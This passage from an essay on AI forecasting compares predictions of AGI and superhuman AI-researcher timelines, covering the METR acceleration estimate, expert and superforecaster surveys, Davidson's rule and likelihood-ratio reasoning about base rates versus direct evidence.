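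Mayland nevertheless gave AI a 40% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030, mainly because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested that a solution might be close. The median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of very accurate predictions) each said about 20%. A solution counts in the forecast only if the Clay Institute recognises it, which takes at least two years from publication.

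Forecasts of advanced AI have moved away from historical averages in the same way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

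That was a large change in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly moved and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's figures implied. Direct evidence can be much more informative than a base rate, but models built on it can also be badly wrong.

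Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up research but thinks others have overreacted. METR's report is about automating AI research, and AI that excels at that might still lack the data to master other fields. Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast, but Tadepalli doubts this because OpenAI researchers' answers about what they would give up to keep the latest models imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

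In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position in between, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed in April and May 2026, was more cautious. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The 80% and 25% figures together imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Davidson's rule, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, gives 3.4% for the same date. Cautious forecasts of AI progress have not been reliably accurate lately, either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of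 progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

If the survivorship correction cuts the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036, calculated from the end of 2026, falls from 5.6% to 2.6%. A forecaster can then account for direct evidence by multiplying the prior odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it will not. With a likelihood ratio of 100, the two chances become 86% and 73%. The correction lowers the odds by a factor of 2.2, however strong the evidence is.

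Forecasters disagree by much more than that about the evidence. Starting from 1/300, the expert panel's 20% by 2039 implies a likelihood ratio of about 7. Lifland and colleagues give 35% to 65% for 2027 alone, which implies a ratio between 200 and 700. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different definitions and dates, and the panel answered before METR's report. But even a large error in counting unmet goals would now change a forecast less than the choice between these two readings of the evidence.
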